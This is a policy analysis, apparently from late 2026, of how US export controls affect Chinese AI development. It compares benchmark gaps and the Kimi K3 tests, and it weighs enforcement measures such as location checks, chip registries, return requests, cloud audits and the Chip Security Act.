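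The lag in months has shrunk, but the gap in scores has hardly changed. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, a gap of nine points. The gap has averaged eight points in 2026, and individual scores are uncertain by several points. Both American and Chinese models improved faster in 2026 than before, so the same gap in points now represents less time.

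Government testers find similar lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from six months earlier. At hacking, it matched a model only four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

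The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and two American models from April 2026 the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in public software | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
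| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

All three models score near the maximum in mathematics, so the mathematics test no longer separates them. The gap is widest on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and on ExploitBench. Developers cannot train on a private test's questions, so PortBench is probably the better guide to what the models can do on unfamiliar work.

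This helps to explain why other sources report almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by 2.7% in March (quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero*, 2026). Earlier editions took such percentages from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 edition did too, a 2.7% lead on a rating of about 1,500 means users preferred the American model about 56% of the time. Many of the questions users ask are easy enough for both models to answer well. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower.

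More recent forecasts point the other way. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of the export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### The Kimi K3 tests

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best evidence both for and against the view that the controls have slowed Chinese AI. When it came out in July 2026, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website or program that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also placed above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general text ranking while costing 40% less.

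A week later the British and American institutes published hacking tests of the same model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the American leaders. In ExploitBench's 41 tasks, K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result. The leading American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The two strongest models completed the whole attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, compared with one for K3.

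Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. Testing without those safeguards is still the right way to compare what each country's developers can build. The simulated network also had no defenders, so the tests did not show that any of the models could break into a well-protected company.

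The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the uneven results. This is plausible because American models answer ordinary coding questions freely but refuse many questions about attacks, which leaves less to copy. Moonshot may also have put more of its limited computing power into the work its customers pay for.

### Shortages, prices and Beijing's own limits

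Some Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes similar caution across the industry in January, when Justin Lin of Alibaba said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

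Founders may exaggerate shortages to excuse weak results, but they also want to impress investors, and V3.2's technical report was written partly to show off the model. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, however, examines a statement by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware is much more useful for training than DeepSeek's earlier failure with Huawei's chips suggested.

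The premium buyers pay for smuggled chips is better evidence than complaints. At one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, a given budget buys half to two-thirds as many chips. In the cases Epoch AI lists, one dealer's chips cost about 1.3 times the original price and another's about 2.1 times. These cases date from 2024 and 2025, and lawful H200 sales may have reduced the premium since then.

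In Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*, Leland Miller of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, attributes the alleged Supermicro scheme to "enormous desperation" for advanced chips. The scheme suggests that Chinese chips were not a good enough substitute, but it does not show how much better Chinese models would have been if the buyers could have ordered from Nvidia.

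The Chinese government has made the shortage worse. The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government wants companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, and it has raised concerns about the security of American chips.

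The H200 may be a larger example. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the January 2026 licensing policy could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. By Grunewald's estimate, only about 40,000 H200s have arrived. American licensing conditions may account for some of the shortfall, but a government desperate for computing power would presumably have welcomed the chips. Still, Beijing's reluctance is partly an effect of the controls, since a country that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason not to depend on it again.

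### Why is cause hard to show?

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because no country comparable to China could buy chips freely. Europe is a poor comparison, but it shows that access to chips is not enough on its own. The French company Mistral could buy Nvidia's best hardware, but its Mistral Medium 3 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, below the 139 that DeepSeek's R1 scored in January. There is also no good comparison over time, because Epoch AI's measurements of the gap begin in 2023, after the first controls.

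The rules also kept changing, and each change affected Chinese models only after a delay. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. V3's success therefore shows that the 2022 rule was badly designed, but it is weak evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it.

A lack of money, rather than the controls, could explain why Chinese AI companies lag. American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, more than 20 times China's disclosed total, according to China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* (2026). The disclosed total probably misses much state funding and spending by companies such as Alibaba. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they might have bought far fewer chips even without the controls.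 A shortage of chips also reduces the money a company has, because it has less to sell and attracts less investment.

Improvements in efficiency make the effect of a chip shortage smaller and harder to see. Suppose that a model's ability depends only on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and that both countries use equally good methods. Computing power grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett cites efficiency gains of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, so the product grows 7.5-fold to 150-fold a year. If the leader has R times as much computing power, the follower reaches the leader's current level after t years, where 7.5^t = R at the slowest growth rate and 150^t = R at the fastest.

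| Leader's advantage (R) | Lag with slow progress | Lag with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 months | 1.7 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 3.9 months |
| 10 | 13.7 months | 5.5 months |

The American companies now have an advantage of roughly five, and most of the measured lags fall between the two figures in that row. Without smuggled and rented chips, the advantage would be about ten, so by this model those chips have saved Chinese developers two to four months.

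Nobody knows what the American advantage would have been without controls. If Chinese companies would have bought half as much computing power as the American ones, the controls have delayed them by 2 to 5.5 months. If they could not have afforded more than they have now, the controls have not delayed them at all. The model also leaves out distillation, which can narrow the gap between Chinese and American AI systems even if the gap in computing power stays the same or grows.

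### The strongest case for each side

Supporters of the controls can argue that China is short of computing power, the one input the United States set out to restrict. Excluding smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power has fallen to just over 5%, and CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot make up the difference. Chinese companies pay high prices for smuggled chips, and no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index.

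Supporters of the controls have to explain why China's lag in months shrank while the rules were mostly getting stricter, and why Chinese models are so cheap. UK AISI calculated that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Supporters can answer that the whole field sped up, that Chinese developers copied American models, and that scarce chips led those developers to design models that are cheap to run. These answers are plausible, but the second is awkward for supporters, because if copying can keep China within a few months of the frontier, restricting chips delays it less than the gap in computing power suggests.

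Chinese companies have paid twice the normal price for unsupported chips and rented others in Malaysia, which suggests that a shortage of computing power is holding them back. The eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index is also hard to reconcile with the claim that China has caught up. Critics can point out that smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so more than half of it got past the controls. They can also argue that Moonshot still built a model that beat the best American ones at some tasks, and that lower investment could explain the remaining gap.

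The evidence suggests that the controls have delayed Chinese AI without stopping it, and a delay is more useful for some purposes than for others. American developers can use a lead of several months to build their next models, and companies can use it to fix their software before attackers get equally good tools. But attackers have had tools good enough to attack small, weakly defended networks since Moonshot released K3's weights.

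## Which measures would make evasion harder?

Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count, so better enforcement would make the most difference there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten ways to check whether exporters and their customers obey the chip rules. None requires a new chip design, and each could start within about a year.

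| Check | Already in use? | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing chips through export documents | In similar forms | Low |
| On-site inspections | Yes | High |
| Inspections by fixed video camera | In similar forms | Medium |
| Video walkthroughs directed by an auditor | In similar forms | Medium |
| Random requests to send chips back | No | High |
| Location checks by signal delay | No | High |
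| Closer checks on customers | Yes | Medium |
| Audits of those customer checks | In similar forms | Medium |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | In similar forms | Low |
| Audits of the computing power clouds supply | No | Medium |

A "high" rating means that even a well-funded, state-backed buyer would find the check difficult to evade. The ratings are the two researchers' own judgement, not test results. The researchers acknowledge that most of the checks rely to some degree on trusting the exporter or the chips' owner, who could falsify the evidence, but they argue that fooling several checks is harder for a smuggler than fooling one.

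### Money and inspectors

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. That is more than twice the agency's 2024 budget of about $191 million, but less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald think even that amount would leave BIS short of resources. In 2025 CNAS found that one BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Since then BIS has taken on licence applications for five more countries and for data centres with Chinese tenants.

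More money would help against any route that involves a shipment or a known company, and Congress can provide it through the ordinary budget. But new officers take time to train, and they can enter a foreign data centre only if its owner and usually the host government cooperate.

Private auditors could do some of the checking if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid their own auditors, BIS would have to recheck some of the results, because an auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client.

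### Before the sale

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address, incorporation date and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald propose that, for risky orders, exporters also identify the customer's real owners, search corporate records for links to restricted companies, and file a signed form with BIS. Software can do much of the searching, but it can miss an owner whose records are incomplete or out of date.

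The form could also make it easier to hold sellers liable. Nvidia and the server makers are now responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on only if they knew that the reseller meant to divert it or deliberately avoided finding out, for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing end use. A signed statement that a company had checked the owners and resolved every warning sign would give prosecutors a specific claim to test.

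Congress could make sellers liable for diversion whether or not they knew about it. That would give Nvidia a strong reason to drop suspicious resellers, but the company would probably drop many honest small ones too.

Nvidia's sales network has a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, and many small resellers. Auditing the distributors would therefore cover a lot of trade at low cost, but it would reveal much less about what happens two or three sales later. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but investigators usually need another government's help to see their records.

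### After the sale

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers on its chips with BIS's records. But the Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants filled a site with non-working dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet and confirm that the servers run. Inspectors can also verify a running chip's identity using a secret key built into it, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

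Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

A less familiar idea is to ask owners to send back a few chips at random. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner has diverted a share f of its chips, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

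1 − (1 − f)^n

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had really gone to China, 37% of its chips would be missing, and a request for ten chips would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If an owner had diverted only 1% of its chips, BIS would need to ask for about 300 to have a 95% chance of including a missing one.

The number of chips this check requires depends on the share diverted and hardly at all on the size of the fleet, so the check suits large owners best. Data centres already replace about 0.45% of such chips each year because of faults, which for Megaspeed would be about 600. Giving up another 300 would be a nuisance for Megaspeed, but a company with 2,000 chips could hardly part with that many. The deadline is also less strict than it looks, since a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours.

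Return requests need a central registry of every chip's serial number, owner and location, which BIS does not have. With one, inspectors would also know which chips to look for, and officials could notice when two companies reported the same chip. Recording the first sale would be fairly easy, because Nvidia knows what it ships. Keeping the registry accurate through later sales abroad would depend on resellers and foreign governments.

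### Measuring distance by delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

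If a server in Singapore messages a chip and receives its reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because one that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or, if the network is congested, from the building next door.

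An owner who has moved a chip could forward the server's message to it over a fast line, which adds about a hundredth of a millisecond for every kilometre. The server can detect this only if honest replies are consistent. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, explain that the verifier must set its time limit above nearly all honest replies, and the gap between that limit and the fastest reply gives a cheat room to hide:

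hidden distance = 100 × (time limit − fastest honest reply)

A gap of 10 milliseconds leaves a chip's location uncertain by up to 1,000 kilometres. That would still be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a gap of 1.5 milliseconds could be too large to tell whether a chip there was in Vietnam or China.

Researchers have built a rough prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for Nvidia. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a more accurate system with a 5G radio inside the chip's package. In their simulations, it rejected every reply relayed over 300 kilometres, compared with 2,000 kilometres for ordinary 5G. But nobody has built it, and it could not help with chips already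 sold.

Every version of location checking has the same limits. A chip in a warehouse is switched off and cannot respond, and a smuggled chip in China can stay offline. The useful signal is therefore often a missing response, which is informative only if a registry shows which chips should respond and the law requires their owners to explain why they haven't. Location checks also do nothing about renting, because a response doesn't show who is using the chip.

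### Nvidia's tool

Nvidia introduced a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. It estimates chips' locations from server reports and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The service was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. If all of them were B200s, they would equal about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026.

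Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained what will happen to companies that refuse. It also reports that the cryptographic part works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, not on the H100 or H200. According to researchers at Georgetown University, delay-based checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the data centre's operator also installs the reporting software and can switch it off.

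Making the tool a condition of sale solves part of this problem, because Nvidia can refuse to sell new chips to a customer whose old ones stop reporting. But the risk of being refused, like BIS's threat to restrict future exports, will do little to deter a front company set up for one large order.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, after saying for years that there was no evidence of it. Nvidia had presumably been reluctant to track chips because some customers dislike being tracked, but by then Congress was close to requiring some form of tracking.

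### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March, and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

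House and Senate leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress still had to publish and pass the final text, and the President had to sign it.

The committee's version would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that Commerce could choose from about four mechanisms, only one of which checks location by signal delay. Another is "periodic" inspection. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that these inspections could be announced in advance, so owners could prepare for them. The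 dummy servers in the Supermicro case make this a serious objection. The requirement would also cover only chips exported after it takes effect, and Nvidia may ship another year's worth before then.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about Foster's account.

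Other evidence supports Foster. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was available, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet tracks chips in its own buildings, where nobody in charge is trying to deceive it. It is fairly clear that newer chips can report which country they are in, but much less clear how well the method would work against an owner who wants to hide them.

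### Backdoors and kill switches

China has accused Nvidia of building backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in, into its chips, according to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog. Nvidia has said publicly, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by supporters of the bill of that name, replies that the bill forbids all of these. However, the clause it cites only prevents anyone from reading the bill as requiring them.

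In July 2026 Beijing also denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Doubts about American chips help Huawei, so Beijing gains from them whether or not they are justified. Still, any country would have reason to worry about hardware that sends information to a foreign government.

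A kill switch would be far more effective than a location check, because a smuggled chip would stop working instead of just failing to report. Rajaraman and colleagues propose a system in which a chip computes only while it has a short-lived permit, which it renews by passing a location check. Foster's original 2025 plan would have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up. He intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

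Such a system would also be much more dangerous, because a fault or a successful attack could shut down lawful data centres in many countries at once. Allies that lost access to Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026 might wonder whether the US government would use the switch on them.

### Checks on cloud customers

Cloud companies can check their tenants much as exporters check buyers. Avellar and Grunewald would also have them report twice a year how much computing each large customer has used:

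operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × time × number of chips

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of peak speed can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If the customer rents 250 chips from each of four providers, each sees only a quarter of the total. To detect the full run, providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

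When Avellar and Grunewald wrote, there was no general rule on cloud access for such audits to enforce. The November 2026 rule now fills that gap, but a front company with a plausible business could still pass an audit.

Nvidia now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates chips, according to a report in *The Information* that Faisal describes in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). Because demand exceeds its supply, Nvidia can insist on this in any country, but it also wants to sell chips and has vetted customers badly before.

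### Rules shared by supplier countries

Common rules matter most for the machines and memory that China needs to make its own chips. The proposed MATCH Act would give partner governments 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with US controls. ASML, which expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, would need US permission to service restricted machines there. Negotiators dropped an earlier plan to ban such servicing.

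Suppliers keep some control over lithography machines they have already sold, because the machines eventually need parts and expert repairs. But a deadline set by Congress could make allies less willing to do things Washington cannot compel, such as sharing customs records. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell one another when they refuse a sale. This practice would be a useful model for chips, and allies would find it less demanding than matching every American rule.

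The third bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would do little about smuggling, since those chips are already too powerful to qualify for the more lenient licensing policy of January 2026. Its provisions on remote access could give the November rule a firmer legal basis.

### The cost to lawful buyers

Honest companies will do most of the extra paperwork. International Computer Concepts, an American firm that sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, said customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said the firm would gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool if that helped its customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

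Buyers like these may benefit from accepting automatic location checks if BIS approves their orders faster in return. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports a similar exchange, in which cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

Monitoring also raises privacy questions. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises tenants to find out what data the service collects. A customer list may be more sensitive than a chip's location, because Nvidia can see from it who is buying computing power and how much. BIS could reduce the problem by having an independent auditor hold the lists and report only violations.

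Buyers who dislike these measures have few alternatives for now, since Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If Chinese chips become plentiful, freedom from American monitoring could help sell them, especially in countries that distrust the US government.

The table below rates each group of measures against the ways of getting around the controls. More money for BIS has no column because it would strengthen several of the measures. Even a measure rated "strong" would miss some cases. None of the measures would recover chips already in China or stop weight theft, open publication or the movement of engineers. Customer checks could help a little against distillation if AI developers applied them to model accounts, but developers would still face thousands of false accounts.

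| Route | Checks on buyers, seller liability | Inspections, return requests, registry | Location checks | Cloud customer checks | Common supplier rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk orders by front companies | Some | Strong | Strong on newer chips | None | Some |
| Small lots through resellers | Little | Some | Some | None | Some |
| Chips already smuggled into China | None | None | None | None | None |
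| Chips rented abroad | Some | None | None | Some | Little |
| Foreign dies, memory and tools | Some | Little | None | None | Strong |
| Chips made in China | None | None | None | None | Some, by limiting tools and memory |
| Distillation | None | None | None | Little | None |
| Stolen model weights | None | None | None | None | None |
| Published weights and methods | None | None | None | None | None |
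| Engineers who change jobs | None | None | None | None | None |
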